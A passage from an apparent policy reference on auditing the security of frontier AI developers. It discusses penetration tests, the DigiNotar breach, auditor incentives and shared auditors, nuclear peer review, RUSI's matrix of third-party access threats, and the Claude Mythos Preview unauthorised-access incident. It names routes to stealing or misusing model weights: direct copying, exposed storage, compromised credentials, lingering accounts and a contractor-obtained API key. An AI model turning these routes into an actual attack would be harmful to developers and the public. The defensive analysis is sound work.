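The nearest equivalent of a repeat measurement is a surprise penetration test, in which a separate team tries to break in soon after the auditor reports. A few senior managers authorise the attempt, but the auditor and the security staff don't know about it. If the team gets in through an account that the auditor had reported as closed, the audit was probably bad, unless someone reopened the account after the audit.

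Other outcomes are harder to interpret. The team might exploit a flaw that nobody knew about at the time of the audit, or get in through a system outside the audit's scope. If it fails to get in, the auditor may have done good work, or the team and the auditor may have missed the same weakness. A surprise test can therefore expose some bad audits but cannot show that an audit was good.

Another method is to plant a fault. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal in which whoever commissions an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. They considered repeat readings a good substitute when the inspector is measuring pollution, but planting a fault may suit security better because the tester knows the right answer. A regulator could, for example, have a company leave a former employee's account open on a machine that holds only a decoy file. An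 auditor who examines that machine and reports no such accounts is clearly wrong. However, someone at the company has to know about the fault and could warn the auditor.

Repeat checks also deter less when each auditor has few clients. In Gujarat, one audit team could take on up to 15 plants a year. If each audit independently has a 20 percent chance of a repeat check, the chance that a team faces at least one is

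1 − 0.8^15 ≈ 0.96

or 96 percent. For an auditor with two AI developers as clients, it is only 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, or 36 percent. A regulator could instead recheck part of every audit. Suppose an auditor has wrongly passed five of the 262 controls for SL3. A second team that retests 52 of them at random, about a fifth, would include at least one of the five about 67 percent of the time. Random sampling suits this purpose better than it suits the audit itself, because auditors cannot tell which of their results someone will retest.

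### The DigiNotar breach

When someone visits a secure website, the browser checks a certificate that confirms the site's identity. A certificate company signs the certificate with a secret key, and anyone who can use that key can make a false site look genuine. Like model weights, signing keys are digital secrets worth far more than the machines that hold them, although a key is a much smaller file.

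DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate company founded in 1998, had been registered with the national telecommunications regulator since 2003. It issued certificates for websites, government services, and electronic signatures with the legal force of handwritten ones. In the summer of 2011, an intruder used its systems to issue false certificates.

The Dutch security firm Fox-IT carried out the main technical investigation for DigiNotar and the interior ministry. Its report, *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), dates the first break-in to 17 June and the first false certificate to 10 July. DigiNotar detected the intrusion on 19 July, cancelled the false certificates it knew about and hired a security firm to investigate. By the end of July, it believed it had contained the problem.

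It had missed a certificate for google.com. For weeks, attackers used it to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, nearly all of them in Iran. The breach became public on 28 August, when someone posted the certificate online. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, criticised DigiNotar in *Operation Black Tulip* for not immediately reporting the attack to its customers or the authorities.

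Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that the intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. They identified 531 false certificates and could not rule out more, because DigiNotar generally kept its logs on the same servers and someone had tampered with the logs. DigiNotar also had almost no records of when its staff had activated the signing keys. It kept these keys in a special device in a highly secured room, but anyone controlling the servers could use a key while it was active, without copying it. An auditor of an AI developer would likewise have to check who can run the model on the developer's own servers, as well as who can copy the weights.

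### What the auditors had examined

In *Evaluatie PKI*, written for two ministries, IJzinga and Vlug (2012) evaluated the Dutch schemes for auditing certificate companies. The companies hired the auditors under contracts that kept the findings confidential. The national accreditation body approved the auditors to examine management systems, meaning a company's processes for running its business. The auditors also looked at samples of the technology, but the schemes did not systematically require this. Some information security rules were too vague to test.

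Auditors recorded departures from the standard, but in practice they did not withdraw a company's statement of conformity because of them. Companies had weeks or months to correct a fault, and in some cases an important component was not properly configured for years. The regulator relied on the auditors' statements and requested the full reports once a year. The government had deliberately kept supervision light, partly to spare the companies extra costs.

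These schemes covered government certificates and electronic signatures. A consortium that included browser makers oversaw ordinary website certificates, such as the one for google.com. But the intruder had also reached the server for the government-supervised certificates, so the break-in put those in doubt too.

The telecommunications regulator, which supervised the signature certificates, ended DigiNotar's registration in September 2011. It relied on Fox-IT's first findings, which *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) had set out the week before. DigiNotar went bankrupt within days, and its trustee challenged the regulator's decision.

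According to OPTA's *Beslissing op bezwaar beeindiging registratie Diginotar* (2012), the regulator's reply to the trustee, a single login with a weak password gave access to all the certificate servers, and investigators found no antivirus software on them. The trustee objected that the audits had never flagged the servers' shared set-up or the lack of central logging. OPTA answered that an auditor's silence about a safeguard does not prove it is adequate. It added that it would have judged the company's systems inadequately secured even without a break-in. An auditor could therefore have found serious weaknesses before the attack.

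The official investigations do not establish whether PricewaterhouseCoopers, DigiNotar's auditor, was made lenient by its dependence on DigiNotar's fees. Fox-IT reconstructed the break-in, while IJzinga and Vlug examined the schemes but did not analyse the incident. The Dutch Safety Board's *Investigation Diginotar* concentrated on how the government protects its digital communication with citizens. The Gujarat reform gives auditors a reason to report what they find, but DigiNotar's auditors may not have looked in the right place. Under the same rules, an auditor assigned at random and paid from a pool might also have concentrated on management processes and missed the password.

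DigiNotar had also hired Fox-IT, and the trustee argued that Fox-IT was therefore not independent. OPTA saw no sign of bias and said that dependence on DigiNotar would, if anything, have made the report too favourable. Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013), the court that later reviewed OPTA's decision, noted that nobody had disputed Fox-IT's expertise. Payment by the client, though a good reason to doubt a clean audit, is a much weaker reason to doubt a damaging one.

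### Other ways to pay an auditor

A company can pay for an audit without choosing the auditor. A regulator could assign one and send the company the bill, or companies could pay into a common pool, as in the Gujarat design. If the pool pays a flat fee, the auditor's income no longer depends on pleasing one client. But someone has to decide what each company contributes and what each audit should cost, and auditors will skip work if the fee is too low. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million, so a pool for five AI developers would need $5 million a year. Retesting a fifth of the work might add another $1 million if costs rise in proportion. Who controls the pool is a bigger problem than its cost, because if the five companies run it themselves, the auditors still depend on them as a group.

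Duflo and colleagues estimated that the Gujarat reform cost about $1,300 per plant and had benefits of $7,300, but called the figures far from definitive. A similar calculation for AI audits would need an estimate of how much the audits reduce the chance of theft, and no such estimate exists.

An insurer could pay for the audit instead. If it has to compensate a developer for stolen weights, it wants an accurate report before it sets the premium. Evidence from credit ratings suggests that having the reader pay may help. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. But an insurer cares mainly about the losses it covers. If criminals use stolen weights to attack a hospital, a policy that covers only the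 developer's lost revenue pays the hospital nothing. An insurer competing for a large client might also prefer an auditor who asks for few expensive repairs, and a developer could go without insurance.

If the government paid auditors, they would no longer depend on the industry for money. But taxpayers would cover a cost that wealthy companies could afford, and the audits would depend on the public budget, as TSA's pipeline reviews did.

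Having a public body assign auditors has other drawbacks. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) predicts that it would reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that the extra bureaucracy may delay audits and limit their supply. Private auditors may also get less access to evidence than a public body would, and may need security clearance. An assigned auditor still has a conflict of interest if it can sell the company other services. *Outsider Oversight* cites research in which financial auditors did worse work for clients who seemed willing to buy such services later. Brundage and colleagues would restrict these sales, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on staff who move between an auditor and a company it audits.

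An assigned auditor also needs time to learn how a company works. For complex businesses, Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year, which would suit an AI developer better than a new auditor every year. But an auditor who stays for years may grow close to the company's staff and become reluctant to embarrass them.

Random assignment works best when there are many auditors. The Gujarat study involved 42 audit firms in its first year, while Brundage and colleagues describe the pool of technical experts in frontier AI as small. If only three or four firms were qualified to audit the protection of model weights, a regulator would soon have to send the same firm to competing developers.

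## When rivals share an auditor: evidence from accounting and nuclear power

When two competing AI developers use the same auditor, each has to trust that its secrets will not reach the other through people who inspect both. Economists call such leaks between an auditor's clients "information spillover." The best evidence comes from financial auditing, where large companies must hire an auditor, only a few audit firms can handle them, and researchers can see who hired whom.

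### Do companies avoid a rival's auditor?

Coca-Cola had been a client of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney since 1924, and PepsiCo had been with Arthur Young since 1965, according to the company history *Ernst & Young*. When the two accounting firms merged in 1989, the new firm dropped PepsiCo, reportedly under pressure from Coca-Cola. PepsiCo went to KPMG, which later planned its own merger with Ernst & Young. That deal collapsed in 1998. One partner attributed the collapse mostly to regulators' objections, but the Los Angeles Times (1998) reported that clients and partners had also worried about direct competitors sharing an auditor.

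Anecdotes like these don't show how companies behave in general. A simple count of shared auditors can also mislead, because similar companies may pick the same auditor for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Aobdia, an accounting researcher, addressed this in a 2015 study by looking for events that changed how much a leak would hurt a company. *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies* (Zhao, 2021) lists these events: three mergers of large audit firms, cuts in import tariffs that made some industries more competitive, and a 1994 change in Texas that weakened noncompete agreements, the contracts that stop employees from joining a rival.

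After a large tariff cut, two companies in the same industry became about 10 percent less likely to share an auditor. In Texas, they became about 5 percent more likely to share one once employees could carry secrets to a competitor, because avoiding the competitor's auditor then gave less protection. These are relative changes. Only about a fifth of pairs shared an auditor to begin with, so the tariff cut lowered that share by two percentage points.

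Bills, Cobabe, Pittman and Stein (2020) seemed to find the opposite. In their data, companies were more likely to share an auditor as their products became more alike. *Auditor Choice and Peer Firms Similarity* (Ben Hassoun, 2023) used a similar design on 36 Tunisian companies. The method turns each company's description of its products into a list of distinctive words and scores the overlap between two lists from 0 to 1. If two companies each use 100 such words and have 30 in common, the score is 0.3. Higher scores went with more auditor sharing in Tunisia too, though the sample was small.

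Both findings can be true because similarity between an auditor's clients has two effects. An auditor who already knows the business does better work, but a leak to a close competitor does more damage. Bills and colleagues measured the combined effect and found that the benefit of expertise usually outweighs the fear of leaks. They also found that similar companies were less likely to share an auditor when a leak would be more harmful, which they judged by competition in the industry, market leadership and research spending. The events Aobdia studied mainly changed how much damage a leak would do, so his results isolate the effect of that fear. Brown and Knechel's *Auditor Client Compatibility and Audit Firm Selection* also shows demand for expertise, as the clients least like an auditor's other clients were about 10 percent more likely to leave.

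Zhao's own study supports this reading. It examines a legal doctrine that lets a court stop an employee from joining a rival if the employee would inevitably reveal trade secrets there. When a state adopts the doctrine, less information leaks through job changes, so shared auditors become a more important route for leaks. Across 226,600 observations of paired companies, Zhao found no average change in how often competitors shared an audit office. But companies with trade secrets started to avoid the audit offices their competitors used. The exception was pairs that both used one of the largest audit firms, which became more likely to share an office. Zhao attributes this to the largest firms having more reputation and money to lose if they leak information.

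AI developers are probably among the companies more reluctant to share an auditor with rivals, because they are few, compete hard, and keep their methods secret. Aobdia's earlier dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, found the most reluctance in concentrated industries and among secretive manufacturers. But many leading American developers are based in California, where courts refuse to enforce most noncompete agreements. As in Texas, a developer gains less by avoiding a competitor's auditor when its engineers are free to join that competitor.

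Investors, however, may want rivals to share an auditor. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* (2026) describes a study of nearly five million yearly pairings of companies in the same industry. Pairs with a common investor were 4.2 percent more likely to use the same auditor. An investor with stakes in two AI developers might likewise prefer that both use the same auditor, because the reports would be easier to compare.

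### What actually passes between clients

Fear of leaks by auditors is much better documented than actual leaks. Kleppe (2020) wrote in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance* that evidence of auditors transferring operational information between companies was sparse. Auditors have good reason to hide leaks, and researchers can only infer them from what clients do afterwards.

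The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 forced all its clients to find new auditors at once, which gave researchers a chance to study the effects of sharing an auditor. According to Aobdia's dissertation, companies with the same auditor made more similar decisions about investment, research and advertising than other companies. After the collapse, former Andersen clients grew less alike. Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026), in *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, studied pairs of companies that began sharing an auditor after the collapse. Once two companies shared a local audit office, they cited each other's patents 6.0 percent more often than pairs with different offices. The increase came only after the new auditors had spent time with their clients.

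Patents are public, so this doesn't prove that auditors gave away secrets. Tian and colleagues think the auditors helped clients see which published inventions were commercially promising. Even that kind of help would worry an AI developer. An auditor who has seen which research projects get the most computing power at one company could steer another by asking better questions, without mentioning the first company or breaking a confidentiality agreement in a way that could be proved in court.

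Some spillover of security knowledge is desirable. An auditor who finds a good way to limit data transfers at one developer could recommend something similar to the next, and the public would benefit if both used it. The company that invented the safeguard loses little, since its customers don't choose it for its transfer limits. It would lose far more if the auditor passed on a training method. Confidentiality rules for AI audits should therefore let auditors reuse general lessons about defences, while keeping them away from research secrets they don't need to see.

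### How nuclear operators review one another

For more than four decades, American nuclear operators have let competitors' staff inspect their plants. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) delayed new licences and ordered expensive changes across the industry, including at plants with good records. By the end of the year, the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

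About every two years, INPO sends a team of around 20 people, some its own employees and others on loan from other operators, to a plant for roughly two weeks. The team studies the plant's records beforehand, but on site it spends much of its time watching how a control-room crew handles a simulated emergency, whether mechanics follow procedures, and whether supervisors correct careless work. The team discusses its observations with plant staff during the visit, so the staff have a chance to correct mistakes. At the end, it briefs senior executives on what needs to improve. INPO rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5, the operator submits a plan, and the next team checks whether the plan worked.

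The public does not see the rating. The NRC can read the reports but does not publish them. After a campaign group requested other safety reports that INPO had supplied voluntarily, under the Freedom of Information Act, a federal appeals court in 1992 let the NRC withhold them. The ratings have been much less private within the industry. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes a yearly meeting at which INPO's president showed chief executives each company's rating by name. A chief executive with a poor score sat among colleagues who knew that their own businesses depended on the safety of his plant.

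Poor ratings also cost money. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer owned by the operators, covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums. Under federal law, every owner may also have to contribute more than $100 million per reactor to compensate the victims of a serious accident at any plant.

Peer pressure has not always been enough. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The NRC shut the plant in 1987 after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the owner's board a scathing letter, and the company's top two executives soon left. Utilities knew that the NRC could close a plant, which gave INPO's private warnings more force. But INPO and the NRC both missed damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio for years. In 2002, workers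 there found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel.

### Which of these conditions exist in AI

| Condition | US nuclear operators | Leading AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| One company's failure hurts the others | Yes, through new rules, public opinion and shared liability | Partly, since governments may restrict everyone but customers can switch to a competitor |
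| Others would learn of a serious failure | Almost certainly | Perhaps not, since a copied file leaves the original in place |
| Competition | Mostly regional monopolies when INPO began | Intense |
| Secrets a reviewer could take home | Few that would win customers elsewhere | Training methods, designs and research plans |
| Comparable operators | Dozens of plants | A handful of companies |
| Shared insurance | A mutual insurer that uses the ratings | No established equivalent |
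| A regulator behind the reviewers | Yes, with power to shut a plant | No licensing body, though the government has used export controls |

AI developers do have some of the shared interest that held INPO together. If criminals used one company's stolen weights to attack hospitals, lawmakers would probably write rules for the whole industry. The American government has already moved from one developer to the next, restricting Anthropic's models and then pressing OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

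Competition weakens that interest considerably. In 1979 a Pennsylvania household could not respond to Three Mile Island by buying electricity from a utility in Georgia, but a company that uses Claude can switch to GPT within weeks. After a theft at one developer, its competitors could therefore gain customers before they faced new rules. The developer could also hide a theft more easily than a utility could hide a meltdown.

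AI companies would also find it harder to copy the nuclear industry's practice of lending staff for inspections. A reactor engineer who spends two weeks at another company's plant learns little that would help their employer win that company's customers, but an OpenAI security specialist inspecting Anthropic's research servers might learn how Anthropic trains its models. A peer review body for AI would therefore need permanent staff. It could ask the companies to lend only experts on building security, staff vetting or ordinary networks, who need to see less of the research.

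### Why an anonymous average can reveal a score

With only a few AI developers, a comparison like the one on the DHS survey dashboard would give away a competitor's result. The following example is this reference's own. Three developers go through a security review. The reviewer tells each its own score, the average of 50 and the minimum of 40, without naming anyone. A developer that scored 44 knows that one competitor scored 40, and can work out the other's score:

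3 × 50 − 40 − 44 = 66

It still doesn't know which competitor scored 40, but a remark from a former employee could reveal that. The company that scored 40 learns only that its two competitors average 55. If the average comes from 100 companies, a company using the same method learns only that the other 98 average about 50.2.

Rounding the average helps little. If scores are whole numbers and the reviewer rounds the average to the nearest whole number, the third developer must have scored 65, 66 or 67. Hiding the minimum is better, because the developer with 44 would then know only that its two competitors average 53. But changes in the average over time can also reveal scores. Suppose five developers average 50, a sixth joins, and the average falls to 48. If nobody else's score changed, the newcomer scored 6 × 48 − 5 × 50 = 38.

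American competition authorities once had a rule of thumb for this problem in their healthcare guidelines. They would normally not challenge a survey of prices if an independent party ran it, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and none accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. They withdrew the guidelines in 2023, so meeting these conditions no longer protects anyone. The conditions are still a useful benchmark, and an average of three developers' data would fall well short of them.

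The reviewer could report only whether a company passed or failed. That hides the scores, but in a small group, publishing the total number of passes can still reveal a company's result. If only one of three developers passed, that developer knows that both competitors failed. A reviewer should therefore publish either each company's result with its consent or no total.

Pass-or-fail reporting also puts pressure on auditors in borderline cases. In Gujarat, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit, and a security auditor who wanted to keep a client might similarly turn a narrow failure into a pass. The company should still get a detailed private report that measures it against the published standard. A security manager could then show the board that, for example, 14 SL3 controls are missing and ask for money without needing a competitor's score.

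### One auditor or five?

An intruder who reaches a shared auditor's files could learn the weaknesses of several developers at once. This is also the reference's own example. Assume that each auditor has a 2 percent chance of a breach in a year, that the chances are independent, and that a breach exposes the auditor's notes on all its clients. If five developers use five separate auditors, the chance that at least one developer is exposed is

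1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 0.096

or 9.6 percent. The chance that all five are exposed in the same year is about one in 300 million. With one shared auditor, there is a 2 percent chance that all five are exposed and a 98 percent chance that none is. The expected number of exposed developers is 0.1 a year in both cases, because 5 × 0.02 = 0.1 and 0.02 × 5 = 0.1.

Which arrangement is safer depends on how much harm each further theft adds. If the five models are about equally capable, a thief who wants a dangerous model needs to steal only one. The public might then prefer the shared auditor, which makes it much less likely that anyone's notes leak. A government more worried about losing the secrets of its whole AI industry at once would prefer separate auditors. Using two auditors would be a compromise, with about a 4 percent chance of at least one breach and a 0.04 percent chance of losing all five sets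 of notes.

The 2 percent would probably change, though. A shared auditor is a more attractive target, and if its yearly risk rose to 4 percent, the expected number of exposed developers would double. But it could also spend five clients' fees on one well-protected system, and if that cut its risk to 1 percent, the expected number would halve. There appear to be no public figures on how often intruders reach security auditors' files, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

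Keeping the evidence at the developer's premises, as Brundage and colleagues suggest for the most sensitive material, would reduce the harm either way. An intruder at the audit firm might still learn that a developer had failed a control, which would help a thief, but would not find the details of how to reach the weights.

A developer that stores the evidence on site could alter it before a second auditor repeats the work. The first auditor can guard against this by taking away a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from its contents. If someone changes even one line, the file no longer matches its code. The code does not reveal the contents, as long as the auditor adds random data to short files whose contents a thief could otherwise guess. The developer could still delete a file, but the auditor could report that it was missing.

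### Few auditors, and teams that cannot talk to each other

The small pool of qualified auditors may shrink further, because some of them sell consulting to the companies they would audit. Zhao notes that American law made the same problem worse in accounting after 2002 by barring auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audited. A shortage of auditors can then reduce the number of audit firms. In *Labor Supply and M&A in the Audit Market*, Abramova (2024) found that a rule that reduced the supply of accountants led to more mergers between audit firms and a more concentrated market.

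A market with few auditors can still produce good audits. Going Concern's *Fewer Auditors in the Game, Perfectly Fine Audits?* reports on research that found little competition among auditors of large companies but did not find it harmful. The researcher, Ciconte, pointed out that serving such clients takes investment in technology and skills. But AI security auditors so far lack the regulator and decades of case law that financial auditors work under.

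The obvious way for competitors to share an audit firm is to give each its own team. Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2020), in *Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, found that competitors worried about leaks avoided sharing an audit partner, the person in charge of the audit, but would still use the same office. Zhao, however, found that companies with trade secrets avoided audit offices that a competitor used, so separate partners may reassure most clients but not the most secretive ones.

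Audit teams for competing AI developers would need more separation than having different partners. No one should work on two competing developers in the same year, and the teams should keep their files on separate systems. If both teams use one network, the shared-breach calculation still applies, even if their staff never speak to each other. The firm would also need to limit what its quality reviewer sees, because someone who checks both teams' evidence in detail could pass information between them. The reviewer could read one developer's evidence on site and see only the conclusions for the other.

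Separating audit teams lowers quality somewhat. *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices*, a study of American audit partners, found that companies had to correct their accounts less often when partners in an office had more opportunity to share industry knowledge. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that clients who share a partner can also pay lower fees and have fewer errors when they are not worried about spillovers. Teams could recover some of the lost quality by sharing test procedures without client details. For example, one team might tell another to search backup machines for stray copies of weights, without saying which client had left one there.

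Separate teams also require more specialists, who are scarce. If each audit needs, say, six specialists in weight security, five separate teams need 30, whereas one team that visits the developers in turn needs six. A small profession might not be able to supply 30 in its first years. A reasonable start would be to separate only the few people who see research secrets and let those who inspect doors, cameras and staff records work for several clients.

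### When auditors go to work for clients

An auditor who takes a job at a developer knows how audits work. Smith School of Business describes interviews with former financial auditors who had moved to audited companies. They used their experience to anticipate problems and talk to the auditors early. Some felt they understood the work better than the senior auditor in charge of the file. This can make an audit faster, and former auditors may persuade managers to fix faults before the auditors find them. But they also know which systems auditors tend to skip, and could arrange the evidence accordingly.

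An auditor who goes to work for a former client's competitor can also bring knowledge of that client's weaknesses and plans. A waiting period like the one Brundage and colleagues propose would let some of this knowledge go out of date. A network plan may be useless after a year, though a good training method might stay useful longer. The waiting period has to be short enough, or well enough paid, that specialists still want to become auditors. Developers could also agree to bar anyone who has read a client's research secrets from doing similar research for a competitor during that time, but California courts might not enforce this.

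### Narrow scopes and the cost of repairing first

Rivalry gives each developer a reason to show an auditor as little as possible. Suppose one developer opens its research servers to the auditor and fails because of what the auditor finds there, while a competitor submits only its public service and passes. Few customers will compare what the two audits covered. The first developer has risked its secrets and got a worse result, so next year it may submit only its public service too.

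A common scope removes much of that disadvantage. It could require every SL3 audit, for example, to cover all copies of the weights of models above a stated capability level, including those at cloud providers. The public summary would name any category the auditor did not see. Developers would then compete on their results but could no longer improve them by leaving out their worst systems. They might still disagree about which models count, so someone other than the developers should decide.

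Repairs create a similar problem. Suppose a developer is two months ahead of its nearest competitor when an auditor finds a fault that takes a month of halted training to repair. The developer loses half its lead if it stops alone, but keeps all of it if the competitor has the same fault and stops for the same month. A competitor that nobody has audited may not know it has the fault, so the first company to accept an audit may also be the first to slow down.

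Most repairs would not require such a halt. A company can close a former employee's account in minutes, and RAND expects developers to phase in the SL3 controls. The auditor's report could separate faults that need an immediate stop from those the company can fix while it keeps working. For large but less urgent repairs, a regulator could audit all the leading developers before setting one deadline. The shortage of auditors limits this approach, because the first developer's faults would remain open until the last audit was finished. A fault that gives an intruder a direct route to the weights must be fixed before then, however much time the company loses.

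Nuclear operators faced a milder version of the problem. A utility that shut down a reactor for repairs had to buy replacement power, which was sometimes very expensive. But it kept its customers and could often ask state regulators to let it recover reasonable costs through its rates, protections that AI developers don't have.

Developers who tried to solve the problem by agreeing to pause could break competition law, because an agreement between competitors to delay products can harm customers even when safety is the reason. A shared auditor could also help companies coordinate if it told each one when the others planned to release a model. Sharing technical details of attacks is much less risky. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to raise competition concerns. Developers would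 face less legal risk if an independent body set the standard and each repair deadline, and if the auditor never passed on prices, release dates or research plans.

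## Outside access as a security risk: the RUSI study and the Claude Mythos Preview incident

An auditor can expose a developer's secrets unintentionally. Each outsider who receives a login or a file is another person an attacker can bribe, trick or impersonate. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is a study of this risk for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security research institute. It covers outsiders who test what closed models can do. Security auditors face many of the same risks but need different kinds of access.

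### How RUSI rated the risks

Hurel and colleagues held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including AI engineers, model testers, cybersecurity specialists and staff of leading developers. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in how much outsiders may see. But the recommendations do not obviously favour developers, since they make the developer responsible for every technical safeguard and do not make the tester solely responsible for any safeguard.

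The main result is a matrix that rates how much each of eight kinds of access contributes to each of eight threats. A "high" rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that kind of access. "Medium" means the access helps the attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings rest on published research, known incidents and the experts' opinions. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative, partly because developers disclose few incidents and some threats are still hypothetical.

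The row for reading a model's internals, which include its weights, matters most for theft.

| Threat | Rating | What could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | High | Someone copies the weights directly |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Someone extracts design patterns that help with other attacks |
| Model manipulation | Not applicable | – |
| Jailbreak (getting round the model's safety training) | Medium | Someone studies the internals to find a way past the safeguards |
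| Weaponisation (using the model for real-world harm) | Medium | Knowledge of the architecture helps an attacker |
| Accidental exposure | High | A badly configured storage service leaves the weights open |
| Credential compromise | Medium | An attacker gets a login to the research environment |
| Access persistence (access that outlasts the work) | Not applicable | – |

Theft gets a high rating because software that can read a whole file can usually copy it. A developer can allow reading without copying by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which a tester runs calculations on the weights and takes away only the results. Accidental exposure also gets a high rating, and it has happened before. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers without restricting access to the underlying files, and the full model, weights included, appeared on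 the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

The ratings measure how much a kind of access contributes to a threat, not how much damage the threat could do. Credential compromise can therefore have a medium rating even though an attacker with the right login could take the weights, and two threats with a medium rating can lead to very different losses.

Manipulation does not apply because reading a model leaves it unchanged. It is less clear why access persistence would not apply. If a tester's account stays open after the contract ends, an intruder could use it to copy the next version of the model too. Hurel and colleagues themselves write that lingering access increases the threat for every type of access.

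### What RUSI found wrong with current practice

Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for giving outsiders access to frontier models. Developers decide case by case, their security expectations are inconsistent, and the words for levels of access vary between contracts and countries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for appropriate access but does not define it. Developers restrict access because they fear leaks, and testers who see too little can miss the dangers they were hired to find.

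The report recommends a common set of terms, so that two companies promising "full access" mean the same thing. Testers should request only the access their task requires, and developers should build environments that make it hard to gain more. Both sides should agree in advance how to report a breach. Hurel and colleagues also want developers to share information about attacks that exploit outside access, so that evidence can gradually replace the experts' estimates in the matrix.

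These proposals are sensible, but nobody is obliged to carry them out. The report lists forums where developers and testers could agree on standards, but it doesn't propose a body to enforce them. Mitch and colleagues found that a working security regime needs an enforcement body.

### Which access a security audit needs

An auditor can check most of the defences around model weights without receiving a copy of the weights. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), for example, Anthropic says it has reduced the number of accounts with standing (always-on) access to systems that hold weights or customer data. An auditor could check this by comparing permission lists exported before and after the change, and asking why each remaining account needs access. Anthropic also says its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. To check that, an auditor would read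 the network rules and ask who approved each exception.

The auditor does not need to open the weights even to check for stray copies. The developer's staff can run the search while the auditor watches, then the auditor can check the results for files of a suspicious size. Interviews help the auditor learn things that files don't record, such as whether engineers share logins when a deadline is close.

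There are exceptions. An auditor testing whether someone could extract secrets through the model's public interface has to send it queries. A team simulating a break-in needs a realistic chance of reaching the servers, although a decoy file can stand in for the weights.

An audit that gives no access to the weights still carries risk. The closest row in RUSI's matrix covers the computers that run the model, and it is rated high for both credential compromise and access persistence. Hurel and colleagues describe access to this infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. Their row combines knowing how a server is set up with being able to log in to it, but an auditor can often learn the setup without being able to log in, for example by watching an employee type the commands, which leaves the auditor with no password to steal.

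The auditor's findings also need protection. RUSI rates the accidental exposure of test results as a high risk. Keeping such evidence on the developer's premises, as Brundage and colleagues propose, reduces this risk.

### What happened with Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of companies because it feared that hackers would exploit the model's ability to find software flaws. The group included Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

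On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents it had seen. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that the group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes. Fortune (2026) reports that the member's job only partly explained the access.

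Anthropic told the news agency AFP that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through one of its "third-party vendor environments", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model*. The company told CBS News that it had detected no breach outside the vendor's environment and no compromise of its own systems.

Anthropic's August risk report gave a fuller account. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic received an outside tip in April and confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets software send requests to a model. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, and the route stayed open for several weeks. This is probably the incident that Bloomberg reported, because the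 month, the model and the use of contractors' access match. But The Next Web places the contractors at data-labelling firms, while SiliconANGLE describes a firm that does evaluation work.

These reports contain no claim that the weights were exposed. They don't explicitly rule it out, but Anthropic's statement about its own systems is evidence against it, and an API key lets its holder use the model without giving access to the weights. Unauthorised use differs from theft of the model because Anthropic could end the use by cancelling the key but could not recall a stolen copy.

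Unauthorised use can still do serious harm while it lasts. With a few weeks of access to Mythos Preview, a criminal group might have found flaws in a hospital's software. Someone could also have used the access for distillation, which is why RUSI rates theft through ordinary queries as medium.

A later allegation is much less certain. In June, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relayed a Semafor report that the White House had restricted Mythos 5 partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed the model. The report relied on one unnamed person and concerned a different model from the one in the April case.

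### Would an audit have found the contractors' route?

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, an opinion post on AI companies' defences, describes the April incident as a breach of Anthropic's systems, though Anthropic said it occurred in a vendor's environment. The distinction matters for an audit because an auditor who examined only Anthropic's own network might have passed every control there and never seen the platform that the contractors used.

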